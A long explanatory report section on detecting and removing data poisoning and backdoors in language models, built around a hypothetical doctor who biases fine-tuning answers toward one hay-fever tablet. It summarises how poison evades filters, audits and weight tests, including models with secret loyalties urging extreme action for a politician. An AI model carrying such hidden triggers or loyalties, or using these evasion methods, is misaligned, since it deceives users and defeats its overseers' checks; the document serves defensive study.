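A developer with a suspect dataset can also build the defence into training. *P2P* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, October 2025) adds a harmless phrase to 20% to 30% of the training examples and gives those examples new labels. A classifier might learn to answer "positive" or "negative" to an ordinary review, but "C" or "D" when the phrase is present. After training, the developer adds the phrase to every input and accepts only the new labels. The attacker's trigger was tied to an old label, so it has much less influence over the choice between the new ones.

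The developer can use this defence without knowing the trigger or which examples are poisoned. On a news classification task, six attacks on two models succeeded 92% to 99% of the time before the defence and 0% to 2% afterwards. Accuracy changed by between −2.4 and +0.7 percentage points. On mathematics problems, the attack success rate fell from at least 85% to below 1%. The defence was least effective on customer reviews, where one attack still worked 20% of the time.

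The method requires only modest fine-tuning, but someone has to add the safe phrase to every input for as long as the model is in use. Zhao and colleagues tested it only on poison in fine-tuning data, mostly in tasks with a short list of possible answers. It probably wouldn't stop the doctor, because for written answers it keeps the original answer and puts a fixed prefix in front of it. If the developer drew a quarter of the examples at random, they would include about 75 of hers, and each would teach the model to recommend A even when the safe phrase is present.

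### Unlearning when only some of the poison is known

Researchers developed machine unlearning mainly to handle requests to delete personal data, where the developer knows exactly which items the model should forget. After an attack, the developer may have found only some of the poisoned items.

*Corrective Machine Unlearning* (Goel, Prabhu and colleagues, 2024) tested whether a backdoor can be removed from image classifiers when only part of the poisoned data has been found. The researchers added a small white pattern to 1% of the training pictures, gave those pictures a wrong label, and told each unlearning method about only some of them. One method was full retraining without the identified pictures, which is normally the standard that faster methods try to match. Even retraining brought no improvement until the developer had found at least 80% of the poison. In a set of 50,000 pictures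 with 500 poisoned, finding 80% leaves 100, which were enough to teach the new model the same backdoor.

If the developer found and deleted 240 of the doctor's 300 answers, the remaining 60 might still be enough to change the model, since GPT-3.5 Turbo learned to switch languages from a similar number of examples.

One method did better by shrinking the weights that matter far more to the known poisoned data than to the rest. It removed the backdoor when Goel and colleagues had identified only 10% of the poisoned pictures, but it lowered ordinary accuracy by about 9 percentage points on one dataset and 3 on another. The method failed completely when the team instead swapped labels between two similar classes, such as cats and dogs. They found that the white pattern depended on a few unusually important weights, while the confusion between classes was spread across many, which may explain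 the difference. A preference between two similar tablets may be more like the confusion between classes.

Finding more of the poisoned data would help all of these methods. *Delta-Influence* (2024) uses influence functions to find it, starting from as little as one affected test case, and the developer then retrains without it. Someone must still recognise at least one bad answer first.

### Retraining from a clean checkpoint

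The most dependable remedy is to return to a checkpoint (a saved copy of the model) from before the poison arrived and repeat the later training without the suspect data, so that the new model never learns the backdoor. The developer needs to know which source to exclude, but not what the trigger is or which of a contributor's answers are poisoned, because it can drop the contributor's whole batch.

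The cost depends on when the poison entered. The training times in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* allow an estimate for the 4-billion model, in hours of work by one Nvidia H200 chip:

| Stage | Calculation | Chip-hours |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 4.5 days × 24 hours × 16 chips | 1,728 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 7.7 hours × 8 chips | 62 |
| Preference training | 25 minutes × 8 chips | 3 |
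| Reinforcement learning | 9 hours × 4 chips | 36 |

If the poison was in the pretraining data, the developer has to repeat all of the training, which takes about 1,830 chip-hours, but if it was in the fine-tuning data, the developer can repeat only the last three stages, which take about 100 chip-hours, or 6% of the total. A developer that uses much of its compute on reinforcement learning would save a smaller share, and it would also have to repeat its safety tests. The doctor's answers were fine-tuning data, so repeating the last three stages would be enough, provided that the developer kept the checkpoint from before those stages and can tell which answers came from her.

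## Can tampering be detected in the data or in the trained model?

A developer has to suspect the doctor before it can drop her batch. It can look for signs of tampering in the data before training or in the finished model. Crude attacks often show up in one or the other, but detecting a careful attack depends mostly on how much the developer already knows about what the attacker wanted.

### Searching the data

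**Statistical outlier tests** pick out items that differ from the rest. The simplest compare word counts. If a word is 50 times as common in the new dataset as in a trusted one, somebody should read the items that contain it. Other tests turn each item into a list of numbers that represents its content, then look for items that lie apart from the others. One of these, called spectral signatures, computes:

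*outlier score of item x = (v · (h(x) − average h))²*

Here h(x) is the item's list of numbers, and v is the direction in which the items vary most. A batch of poisoned items that share an unusual feature can create such a direction and so get high scores. Such tests assume that most of the data is clean and that the poisoned items share something measurable.

An attacker can avoid giving the poisoned items any common wording. *When Emotion Becomes Trigger* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) studies a third-party data provider who supplies a small part of the fine-tuning data and controls nothing else. The researchers had a language model rewrite ordinary requests in a strong emotional tone, such as hostile or humble, and paired them with the attacker's chosen response. On their main instruction-following dataset, 364 of these items made up 1% of the training data. The attack succeeded in more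 than 98% of tests on their main models, and its success rate stayed high after the researchers filtered out suspicious words and clustered the samples. A person might do better than the filters, since a few hundred unusually emotional requests with the same reply would look strange side by side.

**Screening by a language model** means having a model read each item and rate how suspicious it looks. This works only if the problem is visible in the item itself. The doctor's answers would probably pass, because each one recommends a good tablet and gives a plausible reason.

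**Tracing** starts from a bad answer and works back to the training items that contributed most to it, for example with influence functions. Someone must already have noticed the bad answer, so tracing is more useful for cleaning up known tampering than for detecting it. No single answer from the hay-fever model is wrong, so a developer would have nothing to trace until someone compared many of its answers.

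### The base-rate problem

Even an accurate screen produces mostly false alarms when poison is rare. Suppose a developer screens 1 million items, of which 250 are poisoned. The screen catches 90% of the poisoned items and wrongly flags 1% of the clean ones:

*true alarms = 250 × 0.90 = 225*

*false alarms = 999,750 × 0.01 ≈ 10,000*

Only about one alarm in 45 is real, and checking all 10,200 at five minutes each would take one person about 850 hours. The total number of alarms doesn't help much either, because a clean dataset would produce about 10,000. A total of 10,200 would look normal unless the developer knew the false-alarm rate very precisely.

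The developer could instead delete every flagged item without reading it. That would remove about 1% of the data and leave only 25 poisoned items, probably too few for a simple backdoor, given that 100 documents weren't enough in the pretraining experiments by Souly and colleagues. The base-rate problem is therefore worse for a developer who wants to know whether anyone attacked it than for one who only wants a safe model. But deletion has a drawback if the false alarms cluster in a sensitive subject such as medicine, where the model needs the data.

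Grouping the alarms by contributor would also help, if the developer has records of who supplied each item. An honest person who supplied 300 items would set off about three alarms, while someone who supplied 250 poisoned items would set off about 225.

All of this depends on the assumed 90%. Two studies from 2026 found very different catch rates in practice.

### Visible and invisible poison

*Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, published in May 2026, describes models that encourage users to take extreme action on behalf of a particular politician, but only when the user already seems inclined to. To test screening, the researchers mixed the poisoned conversations with ordinary ones in three different proportions and drew 100 conversations at random from each mixture. Claude Haiku 4.5, a small commercial model, rated each conversation from 1 to 5 for how concerning it was as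 training data, with instructions that didn't mention the attack. Only a rating of 5 counts as an alarm, and precision is the share of alarms that correctly flag a poisoned conversation.

| Poisoned share of the mixture | Conversations rated 5 | Of those, poisoned | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12.5% | 7 | 5 | 71% |
| 6.25% | 5 | 3 | 60% |
| 3.125% | 3 | 1 | 33% |

Precision fell with dilution, but each sample produced two false alarms, so the monitor probably didn't get worse and there was just less poison to find. The three samples together should have contained about 22 poisoned conversations, so the top rating caught roughly 40% of them and wrongly flagged about 2% of the rest. At those rates, a million items with 250 poisoned would produce about 100 true alarms and more than 20,000 false ones, though this is a rough extrapolation from only 15 alarms. The researchers argue that a single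 flagged conversation is enough to start an investigation, which is reasonable when the conversation shows an assistant urging violence for a politician's benefit.

*Phantom Transfer* (February 2026) tested screening on much subtler data. Draganov and colleagues had a model biased towards one subject write short answers, then filtered out every apparent reference to that subject. The remaining answers look ordinary. One of them, for example, converts a temperature.

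The researchers then gave a judge, also a language model, far more information than a real developer would have: the subject, how the attack worked, which model had written the data, and examples of biased answers. According to *Phantom Transfer and the Basic Science of Data Poisoning*, the judge checked each item three times, and a single flag was enough to remove it. The judge still flagged only 1.4% to 5.8% of the items, depending on the subject, although the biased model had written all of them. A judge with no information about the attack flagged 7.8% of a clean dataset.

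In a separate defence, another model paraphrased every answer. The table shows how often GPT-4.1, trained on the paraphrased answers, named the subject as its favourite when asked 50 versions of a suitable question. Models trained on clean data almost never named it.

| Subject | 10% of items removed at random | Items flagged by the informed judge removed | Every answer paraphrased |
|---|---|---|---|
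| Catholicism | 64% | 66% | 44% |
| Ronald Reagan | 80% | 64% | 60% |
| Stalin | 33% | 22% | 8% |
| United Kingdom | 50% | 56% | 44% |

Paraphrasing weakened the effect in every row but never eliminated it. The judges could detect other kinds of tampering. In control tests, they caught every poisoned item in a set built around an odd inserted word. They also caught all 1,035 answers that carried a hidden code and flagged none of the 1,035 ordinary answers mixed in with them.

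Four outlier tests also failed, leaving attack success rates of 30% to 82% in a smaller version of GPT-4.1. The datasets were entirely poisoned, so the tests had no clean majority to compare the poisoned items against, which weakens this evidence. Draganov and colleagues also trained a classifier on real poisoned examples from all four subjects. It chose the right source for about 30% of items, compared with the 20% expected from guessing among the five possible sources. Filtering with it stopped the attack for Stalin but not for the other three subjects.

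The two studies disagree because the poison takes very different forms. Each harmful conversation in the secret loyalty data contains the behaviour that the attacker wants, so a reader can see it. In *Phantom Transfer*, no single item contains the behaviour because the bias is spread over thousands of small choices of wording and framing, and a paraphrase can preserve many of those choices. Paraphrasing also preserved the subject triggers in the benchmark data that Wu and colleagues poisoned.

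The attack in *Phantom Transfer* is limited in practice, though, because its strength depends on the share of the data that is poisoned. A contributor who supplies 1% of a dataset probably couldn't use it, but a company that sells a complete set of model-written answers might be able to.

The doctor's poison is somewhere in between. None of her answers looks wrong on its own, but anyone who counts them will see that she recommends A to all 300 older patients. A doctor choosing between the tablets at random would recommend A even 30 times in a row only about once in a billion tries. A program could therefore check a million combinations of patient and treatment and expect almost no alarms from chance alone. But lopsided patterns often have innocent causes, which are harder to rule out than chance. Some medicines are worse for older people, and the honest doctor from the hospital that stocks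 only A would set off the same alarm. An expert would have to judge each pattern, and neither study tested this kind of check.

### Questioning the finished model

The secret loyalty study also measured how well auditors could expose the finished models through conversation alone. Its main models had 1.5, 7 or 32 billion weights. The audits simulated five levels of auditor knowledge.

| Level | What the auditor knows |
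|---|---|
| 1 | Models can have hidden objectives |
| 2 | Models can have secret loyalties |
| 3 | The same as level 2, plus the condition that activates this loyalty |
| 4 | The same as level 2, plus the politician who benefits |
| 5 | The condition, the politician and the behaviour |

The researchers first used five static techniques, meaning ones with prompts written in advance. They asked the model directly about its loyalty, started a confession for it to complete, and started another inside what looked like its private notes. They also removed the chat format and had it continue a sentence about its loyalty, or had it write both sides of a conversation. Each technique produced 30 answers per model and level.

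At the first three levels, the researchers checked the seven trained models' 3,150 answers by hand and found no genuine detections, even when the auditor knew the activating condition. At level 4, where the auditor knew the politician, detection rates ranged from 0% to 17%, depending on the technique and model. The highest rate came from asking the 7-billion-weight model direct questions, which revealed the tampering in 5 of 30 answers. No technique exceeded 3% on the models trained on diluted poison.

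The researchers also used Petri, an automated auditor that converses with a model and adapts to its replies. At levels 1 to 4, its scores were nearly the same for trained and untrained models. At level 5, where it could act out the right condition on behalf of the right politician, the three main models showed the behaviour in 40% to 50% of conversations. But the smallest untrained model also gave loyal-looking answers in 70% of conversations, because some models go along with extreme requests. To tell loyalty from general compliance, the researchers repeated the audit of the 7-billion-weight model with four other politicians' names. Three of Petri's four scores were higher for the real beneficiary.

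In principle, an auditor could test every plausible beneficiary under every plausible condition. Testing 200 beneficiaries under 50 conditions, with 20 conversations for each combination, would take 200,000 conversations. The researchers consider this too expensive unless the auditor has some way to narrow the search.

Their models may also be unusually hard to expose because the loyalty appeared less reliably in Petri's improvised conversations than in test conversations that resembled the training data. Some of the failures at level 5 may therefore have happened because the loyalty was fragile rather than well hidden.

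An auditor could probably detect the tampering in the hay-fever model by asking a few dozen questions about once-weekly tablets for older patients, but an auditor who didn't know the tampering's target would have no reason to test hay fever rather than thousands of other subjects.

### Looking inside the model

White-box methods examine a model's weights or its activations, which are the numbers it computes while processing a prompt. A developer can use these methods on its own model, but a customer with only chat access can't.

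**Linear probes** are small classifiers that read the activations:

*alarm score = w · h + b*

In 2024, MacDiarmid and colleagues built probes, which are classifiers trained on a model's activations, for the kind of backdoored models described in *Sleeper Agents*. According to *The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026), the probes accurately separated harmless from poisoned behaviour but needed prompts that set off the backdoor, which a real defender is unlikely to have. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (Haselhorst, Flek and Mai, 2026) describes the probes as using generic pairs of contrasting statements, so training one may not require the trigger. Even then, the probe has nothing to detect until someone sends a triggered prompt, so it is better suited to monitoring a model in use than to clearing it before release.

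A good detector also doesn't necessarily identify the cause of the behaviour. *LLM Forensics* (Antoun, Kulumba and colleagues, 2026) studied models that switch language after a known trigger. Some internal features distinguished triggered prompts from others almost perfectly, but turning those features off rarely stopped the models from switching language.

**TrojAI** was a large research programme on finding backdoors in finished models. IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence community, started it in 2020. Teams built detectors, and NIST and other evaluators tested them on hidden collections of clean and tampered models, from image classifiers to language models. The programme's final report, *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), describes two main approaches. Weight analysis looks for statistical oddities in the weights without running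 the model. It is fast and works best on small models when the tester has other models for comparison, but in very large models the traces become too faint. Trigger inversion works backwards from a model's behaviour to the input that causes it. It takes much more computing power, but was arguably the most successful approach in the programme's contests.

TrojAI also found "natural" trojans, which nobody had planted. A model that has mostly seen cows on grass may treat grass as a sign of a cow, and an attacker could exploit that shortcut as if it were a backdoor. Finding a trigger therefore doesn't prove that anyone tampered with the model. Reese and colleagues consider traditional detection infeasible for large language models because there are so many possible inputs and because a trigger can be an abstract idea or the context of a conversation.

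**Reconstructing the trigger** has nevertheless made progress in 2026, mostly for short, fixed phrases. The basic search is:

*trigger estimate = the t that makes the suspected behaviour most likely when added to ordinary prompts*

The developer therefore has to suspect a particular behaviour. Trying every trigger is also impractical, because a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows 125 trillion three-token sequences, so search methods use the model's gradients or other shortcuts. *CSO-LLM* (2026) reports that several older methods recovered a one-token trigger in some models but did much worse with three tokens. *LLM Trojans that Increase Response Lengths and Cost* (2026) tested the newer CSO method on models of up to 12 billion weights. For a three-token trigger, CSO scored 24 to 30 out of 30, compared with 7 to 19 for a rival method.

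A search for a backdoor trigger can also turn up strings that make a model misbehave but that no attacker planted. Hughes, Xing and colleagues, in *can we find whether models have been backdoored*, trained a few hundred backdoored models and assumed that the defender knew the attacker's aim and had the weights but not the data. A standard gradient search recovered none of the planted triggers. It found other strings that made the models misbehave, and many untampered models have such strings too. A method that also measured curvature, meaning how each candidate changes the model's reliance on the weights behind its refusals, recovered 42% of the planted triggers.

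Hughes and colleagues argue that a defender can't find a well-made backdoor without knowing the attacker's aim. A model has countless harmless conditional behaviours, such as answering in Spanish when told to, and an unguided search can't distinguish the malicious one from them. Three other methods try to get around this problem. One exploits the model's memory of the poisoned data, and two compare the suspect model with clean models.

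**Using the model's memory.** Bullwinkel and colleagues, who work at Microsoft, noticed that backdoored models tend to memorise their poisoned examples. Their scanner gives the model only the marker that opens a user's turn and records what it writes under 510 different settings. It collects phrases that keep recurring and ranks them by three signs of a trigger:

*loss = γ × (attention from the prompt to the phrase) + δ × (uncertainty about the output) + ζ × (log-probability of the usual answer)*

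A real trigger tends to have a low loss because the model processes it almost separately from the rest of the prompt, the model's output becomes more predictable, and its usual answer becomes less likely. The constants γ, δ and ζ set how much each effect counts. Finally, the scanner adds the ten best candidates to test prompts and measures whether the output changes.

The scanner detected 36 of 41 models trained to repeat a fixed sentence and 5 of 6 trained to write insecure code. It raised no false alarms on 13 clean models, but that sample is too small to rule out a false-alarm rate as high as 20%. The scanner often doesn't need the exact trigger, because part of it can be enough to activate the backdoor.

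Bullwinkel and colleagues say the method requires no knowledge of the trigger or the behaviour. That is true of the search, but the final step used a different measure for each behaviour, comparing outputs with one another for one and counting security flaws in code for the other. Their 27 general test questions for the fixed-sentence models would probably not reveal a preference that appears only in advice about hay fever. The method also assumes that the trigger is fixed and that the model has memorised the poisoned data. When Haselhorst and colleagues tried it on their own backdoor, they found only weak signs of memorisation.

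**Comparing activations with a clean model.** Haselhorst and colleagues take a public model that they assume is clean and train it to reproduce the suspect's activations on roughly 10,000 ordinary prompts. Those prompts are unlikely to include the trigger, so the clean model learns to match the suspect everywhere except on the hidden behaviour. They then run both models on a wider set of prompts and add up the differences:

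*difference on prompt x = sum over layers of ‖h_clean(x) − h_suspect(x)‖*

One of their suspect models quotes a Harry Potter villain when a user expresses obsession with the series. The researchers tested 518 groups of ten prompts. On one of their measures, the difference for a group that merely mentioned Harry Potter was about six standard deviations above the average, although those prompts didn't set off the behaviour. An auditor can therefore find the relevant topic without guessing the exact trigger.

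That works only when the trigger has related subjects. A random string has none, so Haselhorst and colleagues don't expect their method to find such a trigger from ordinary prompts. They tested only models with 7 to 9 billion weights, and they deliberately wrote a few of the 518 groups to be close to a trigger. In the doctor's scheme, questions about hay fever in older people might stand out, but nobody has tried the method on a slight preference for one of two acceptable answers.

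**Comparing weights with clean models.** Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, looks for the trigger without running the suspect at all. The method measures how strongly the changes made by fine-tuning act on each token in the vocabulary. The raw scores are nearly useless, because two unrelated clean models produce similar rankings, with a correlation of 0.78. The useful quantity is how unusual each score is:

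*standard score = (score in the suspect − average score in clean models) ÷ standard deviation in clean models*

For all 14 ordinary backdoors on two small models, the method's top-ranked token was part of the trigger. The method needs the original model and about five clean fine-tuned versions of it, which a developer could produce. But the two models had only a few hundred million weights, and Khilar cites other work in which a weight-based detector was perfect on models with 1.5 billion weights but only slightly better than chance on models with 7 billion. That fits the TrojAI teams' experience.

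An attacker who knows the test can sometimes defeat it. Khilar added a training penalty that discouraged the weight changes the test detects. The test then failed on all eight models trained this way, and their backdoors still worked every time. Haselhorst and colleagues tried a similar penalty against their own method, but it damaged the backdoor, which then worked on only 13% to 48% of triggered prompts. Both penalties require control of the training code, which the doctor and her vendor don't have.

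In theory, a defender also has a better chance against data suppliers than against someone who builds the weights. Khilar summarises proofs that, under certain assumptions, a person who constructs a network's weights can hide a backdoor that no efficient inspection will find. For poisoned data, however, Kaneko argues that if ordinary training can learn to recognise a trigger from examples, a defender with the weights should be able to reconstruct that trigger. The argument concerns what is possible in principle, and no method tested so far comes close to guaranteeing such a reconstruction for a large model.

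### What a clean result is worth

The table sets out what each method needs and where it has worked or is most likely to fail.

| Method | What the developer needs | Most likely to catch | Most likely to miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outlier tests | Mostly clean data, or a trusted dataset for comparison | Odd words and repeated phrases | A trigger of style, or a dataset that is biased throughout |
| Language-model screening | The data | Items that show harmful behaviour | Items that are acceptable one by one |
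| Tracing | The data and one bad answer | The source of a known fault | A fault nobody has noticed |
| Black-box audit | The beneficiary and the condition | A loyalty the auditor already suspects | A narrow loyalty with an unknown beneficiary |
| Linear probe | Access to activations, and triggered prompts to detect | A triggered prompt as it arrives | A trigger nobody has used yet |
| Trigger reconstruction | The weights, and either a suspected behaviour or memorised poison | A short, fixed phrase | A topic or situation |
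| Comparison with clean models | The weights and one or more clean models | A trigger with related topics, or a fixed phrase in a small model | A random string when comparing activations; a faint trace in a large model when comparing weights |

How reassuring a clean result should be depends on how often the method misses the kind of attack in question:

*chance of tampering after a clean result = p × m ÷ (p × m + (1 − p) × (1 − f))*

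Here p is the chance of tampering before the test, m is the miss rate and f is the false-alarm rate. Suppose the developer starts with p = 1%. Bullwinkel and colleagues missed 5 of 41 fixed-sentence backdoors, so m is about 12%. If f is close to zero, a clean scan reduces the chance of that kind of backdoor to about 0.12%. A black-box audit that never detects the loyalty, as happened at the first three levels in the secret loyalty study, leaves the chance at 1%.

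Nobody has measured m for a slight, conditional bias in medical advice, so the developer can't do this calculation in the doctor's case. A scanner that looks for a fixed phrase and a sharp change in output would probably miss her tampering almost every time, so a clean result would be almost no evidence that she had left the data alone.

A test result that shows no bias can also become outdated. If the developer repeats its comparison across age groups when the once-weekly tablet reaches pharmacies, and asks about that tablet, it will find the bias.

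## What safeguards can a developer place on outside curators?

No test can show with confidence that the doctor's batch is safe, so a developer also needs to limit how much any one contributor can change and to keep the ability to undo those changes. Much of the case for the safeguards below comes from reasoning about how the attacks work, not from trials against hostile experts.

### Deciding who contributes, and how much

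A vendor can check a passport, a medical licence and a live video call before it assigns any work. This keeps out people who use false names and makes it harder for a dismissed spammer to return. It also lets later safeguards link work to a real person. But it can't reveal a motive, so the doctor would still pass. Asking about payments from drug companies might help a little, if she has received any and discloses them. The expense is per person, so it is the greatest burden for projects that hire thousands of people for a few days each. A legal article on Mondaq advises buyers to examine a vendor's subcontractors too before signing a contract.

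Limits on contributions work better by subject than by total. The doctor's 300 answers are such a small part of a fine-tuning collection that a cap of 1% of the whole would never affect her. Suppose instead that nobody may write more than 20 answers about the same condition. The developer then needs 15 doctors to get 300 answers about older hay-fever patients. If the other 14 are even-handed, the formula for the toy model gives:

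*p = (20 + 280/2) ÷ 300 ≈ 53%*

Without the cap, p would be close to 100%. The cap fails if she runs several accounts or recruits colleagues. It is also weaker against her delayed scheme, because the other 14 doctors may never mention a once-weekly tablet, in which case her 20 answers would be the only ones that do. Twenty is at the bottom of the range that taught GPT-3.5 Turbo to switch languages, so the attack might or might not work. The cap also requires the developer to recruit 15 doctors instead of one and to turn away work from its best writers.

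A developer can cap each firm's share of the data for the same reason. A developer that buys hay-fever answers from three vendors can notice that one vendor's answers favour A, unless the same doctor works for all three.

The NIST taxonomy by Vassilev and colleagues (2025) describes a stricter approach, in which the developer splits the training data into parts, trains a model on each and combines their outputs by vote. If all of one curator's work goes into a single part, that curator can corrupt only one vote, which can give a mathematical guarantee against small amounts of poison. However, each model learns from only a fraction of the data, and researchers designed most defences of this kind for image classifiers.

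### Hidden test items and duplicate work

A developer can check a contractor's work by hiding test items in it whose correct answers the developer already knows. Suppose 5% of a contractor's 1,000 comparisons are tests. Someone who clicks at random will fail about 25 of the 50. A saboteur who flips only 20 chosen labels has a 64% chance of failing at least one (1 − 0.95²⁰), provided that the tests cover her subject as often as any other, but one failure in 50 looks like an honest mistake. Comparisons between tablets A and B can't be tested this way because they have no correct answer. The tests also take up 5% of the paid work, and the developer has to replace them once workers start to recognise them.

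Duplicate labelling doesn't require a known answer. Suppose 100,000 items each need one of two labels, and 1% of the workers collude and always choose the wrong one. Honest workers never make mistakes, and the developer assigns the work at random. With one label per item, about 1,000 labels will be wrong. With three labels and a majority vote, a wrong result needs at least two colluders among the three:

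*chance of a wrong result = 3p²(1 − p) + p³ = 3 × 0.01² × 0.99 + 0.01³ ≈ 0.03%*

That is about 30 bad labels, for three times the labelling cost. The benefit shrinks quickly as the share of colluders grows.

| Share of workers who collude | Bad labels, one per item | Majority of three | Majority of five |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1,000 | 30 | 1 |
| 5% | 5,000 | 725 | 116 |
| 10% | 10,000 | 2,800 | 856 |

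Honest mistakes help the colluders, because a single colluder can win a three-way vote if one honest worker also chooses the wrong label. If honest workers choose the wrong label 5% of the time, the vote lets through about 725 bad labels without collusion and about 1,020 with it. Collusion therefore adds nearly 300 bad labels, compared with 30 if honest workers made no mistakes.

Random assignment also matters, because colluders who can pick their own tasks can gather on the same items and win every vote. Specialist work has a similar problem because the pool is small. If only 20 doctors are qualified and two of them collude, both will be on the same three-person panel about 1.6% of the time, more than 50 times the rate in the first example.

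Voting offers little protection when experts write free-form answers. Three doctors answering the same question will write three different texts, so there is no majority to count. If the developer keeps the best-written answer, it may well be the hostile doctor's. If the developer instead asks three reviewers to approve or reject her answer, all three may honestly approve it because it contains no errors.

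The developer could instead keep all three answers. If two even-handed doctors also answer each of her 300 questions, the toy model's chance of recommending A falls from nearly 100% to 67%. This works against the delayed scheme too, because the other doctors also answer her questions about the once-weekly tablet. Collecting three answers triples the cost of the most expensive data the developer buys, so a developer might do it only for a random sample of questions and count which treatment each doctor chooses.

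### Signed records

A provenance record for one answer would list who wrote it, who reviewed it, every later edit and every model trained on it. To make the record tamper-evident, each entry can include a hash of the one before:

*hash of entry n = H(contents of entry n, hash of entry n − 1)*

Altering an old entry changes its hash, so the hash no longer matches the one stored in the next entry. A digital signature on each entry shows whose key was used to approve it.

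NSA's *AI Data Security* (May 2025), joint guidance that the Australian Cyber Security Centre also signed, gives detailed advice on such records. The agencies want the original data digitally signed and each revision signed by the person who made it, including for data used in fine-tuning and human feedback. Permanent edits should be added as new entries rather than overwrite old ones. When a training run opens the database, the developer should verify the database's certificate. If the check fails, the agencies advise aborting the run and auditing the whole database.

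These measures would expose an intruder who used a stolen key to rewrite a vendor's files, unless the key also allowed signing. They don't protect against an answer that was already biased when its author signed it. Against the doctor, they are mainly useful later, when they let a developer find all her work in minutes. They require extra storage and engineering, and the agencies concede that a developer may sometimes need to delete old material from an append-only database.

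### Quarantine and trial models

Quarantine means keeping a new batch out of the training store until it has passed its checks. A vendor may dismiss a contractor for spamming, or discover a break-in, several weeks after delivering a batch. A month's quarantine would catch those cases, but it would also delay the use of every batch by a month. Waiting would catch the doctor's delayed scheme only if the developer held her answers until the once-weekly tablet went on sale.

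The developer can use the time to train two trial models, one with the vendor's data and one without. In RONI, an old version of this idea described by NIST, the developer tests each item separately and excludes it if adding it lowers the model's accuracy. The doctor's answers would easily pass this test, since they are good and would probably raise the model's accuracy. The developer therefore has to compare what the two trial models recommend, as well as how well they perform.

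Large differences take fewer questions to detect than small ones. At the usual statistical thresholds, telling an 85% preference for A from a 50% one takes about 30 questions per model, but telling 55% from 50% takes about 1,600. The developer also needs several training runs of each kind, because chance alone can decide whether a model learns a backdoor, as it did with the credential-leaking agents that Pallakonda and colleagues trained. Small trial models cost less to train but may not learn what a large one would.

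The choice of questions matters more than their number. The doctor's questions mention a once-weekly tablet, which a standard medical test won't. If the developer puts the questions from her batch to both models, the one trained on her answers should name A almost every time for older patients, while the other should split between A and B. The batch contains the trigger, so the developer doesn't have to guess it. An expert would still have to review the differences, because the two models should differ on the subjects the developer paid her to improve. None of the experiments described so far tested this comparison on a preference as slight as hers.

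### Withdrawing a batch

If a developer suspects a batch after release, it can drop the batch and retrain from an earlier checkpoint. It also needs a record of which models used the batch, including any whose own output went into later training data. Without such records, it may be hard to identify which downstream models a bad sample affected, according to the Mondaq article.

Withdrawing a contributor's data takes computing time, removes good answers along with bad ones, and may punish an honest doctor who happened to prefer A. The developer should also be wary when a contributor asks it to delete particular items. In camouflaged poisoning, deleting those items activates the backdoor, so it is safer to remove everything the contributor supplied.

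### What official bodies ask for

The joint guidance is advisory, and CISA's *New Best Practices Guide for Securing AI Data Released* (2025) only encourages organisations to review it. The agencies wrote it mainly for organisations that use AI in their daily work, though parts address those that build large models. Besides signed records, they suggest that buyers "strongly consider requiring" dataset providers to certify formally that their systems contain no known compromised data. This is a weak promise because it covers only known compromises, so a vendor that had never suspected the doctor could sign it truthfully.

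The agencies recommend adding clean data to outnumber a small amount of poison. This would dilute the poison in the doctor's original scheme, but extra clean data made little difference to the distinctive triggers that Souly and colleagues tested. The agencies also suggest that a sudden change in a system's performance points to an attack, while a gradual one is more likely to be data drift, meaning that users' inputs have moved away from the training data. They list entirely new kinds of input as a cause of drift, so if the model's advice shifted as patients started asking about a once-weekly tablet, an operator could easily blame the new product rather than an attack. The agencies state that prescribing precise methods for filtering web-scale data is currently impractical.

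NIST's taxonomy is also voluntary, according to NIST's announcement. The taxonomy recommends access controls, data cleaning and provenance records against targeted poisoning, which it calls "notoriously challenging to defend against". It also cites an impossibility result for defences against subpopulation attacks, which change a model's behaviour towards a whole group with shared features, such as older people with hay fever.

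The EU's AI Act is binding law, but its most specific rule on data poisoning doesn't apply yet. Under that rule, set out on the European Commission's *Article 15* page, high-risk AI systems must be resilient against attempts by "unauthorised third parties" to alter their outputs or performance. Where appropriate, their makers must also take measures to prevent, detect and respond to attempts to manipulate the training data. A hired doctor may not count as an unauthorised third party, since the developer invited her to contribute, but the training data requirement isn't limited to such parties.

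These duties were due to start on 2 August 2026, but an amendment called the Digital Omnibus postponed them. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) dates the amendment to 27 July. According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, the duties now apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone systems in fields such as employment, education and essential services, and from 2 August 2028 to systems that form part of regulated products.

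Under the amending text from the Council of the EU (2026), a high-risk system will also count as meeting the cybersecurity requirements of Article 15 if it meets certain conditions of the Cyber Resilience Act, a separate EU law on the security of digital products. A general-purpose assistant isn't automatically a high-risk system. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) explains that Article 55 sets separate requirements for general-purpose models that pose systemic risk.

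### Stricter proposals

In *AI Integrity*, Banerjee and Aarne argue that developers should give data from vendors such as Scale AI extra scrutiny. They think it likely that developers vet post-training data less rigorously than web data, because companies expect attacks from the public internet and may underestimate people with inside access. They want developers to:

- keep training data in storage that nobody can overwrite, and recompute its hashes periodically;
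- require more than one person to approve any change to a dataset;
- log every filter and edit applied to the data;
- record which model wrote each synthetic example, as a precaution against subliminal learning;
- plant known-malicious samples to check that the data filters still catch them.

The last measure resembles hidden test items, but it tests the filter instead of the worker. Banerjee and Aarne would also keep the filters' workings secret and divide knowledge of them between teams, so that no insider could design poisoned data that passes every filter. They acknowledge that this could produce worse filters and would concentrate power in the few people who understand the whole system.

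They calculate that an attacker who needs to get 250 documents past a filter that catches 99.9% of poison has to plant 250,000. For a model trained on 100 trillion tokens, that is still only 0.00029% of the data. The same calculation is much more favourable to a developer that buys from named people. A filter that caught 90% would force the doctor to write 3,000 answers to get 300 through, which at three hours each would take more than four years of full-time work. A contribution limit would stop her long before that. But the filter has to recognise her answers as poison, and ordinary screening probably wouldn't.

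They also propose a centre where AI companies and government agencies would share reports of attacks. That could help with vendors that serve several developers, since a contractor caught by one company might still be working for another. They warn that existing antitrust protections may not cover information about data poisoning, and want the US government to explicitly exempt it.

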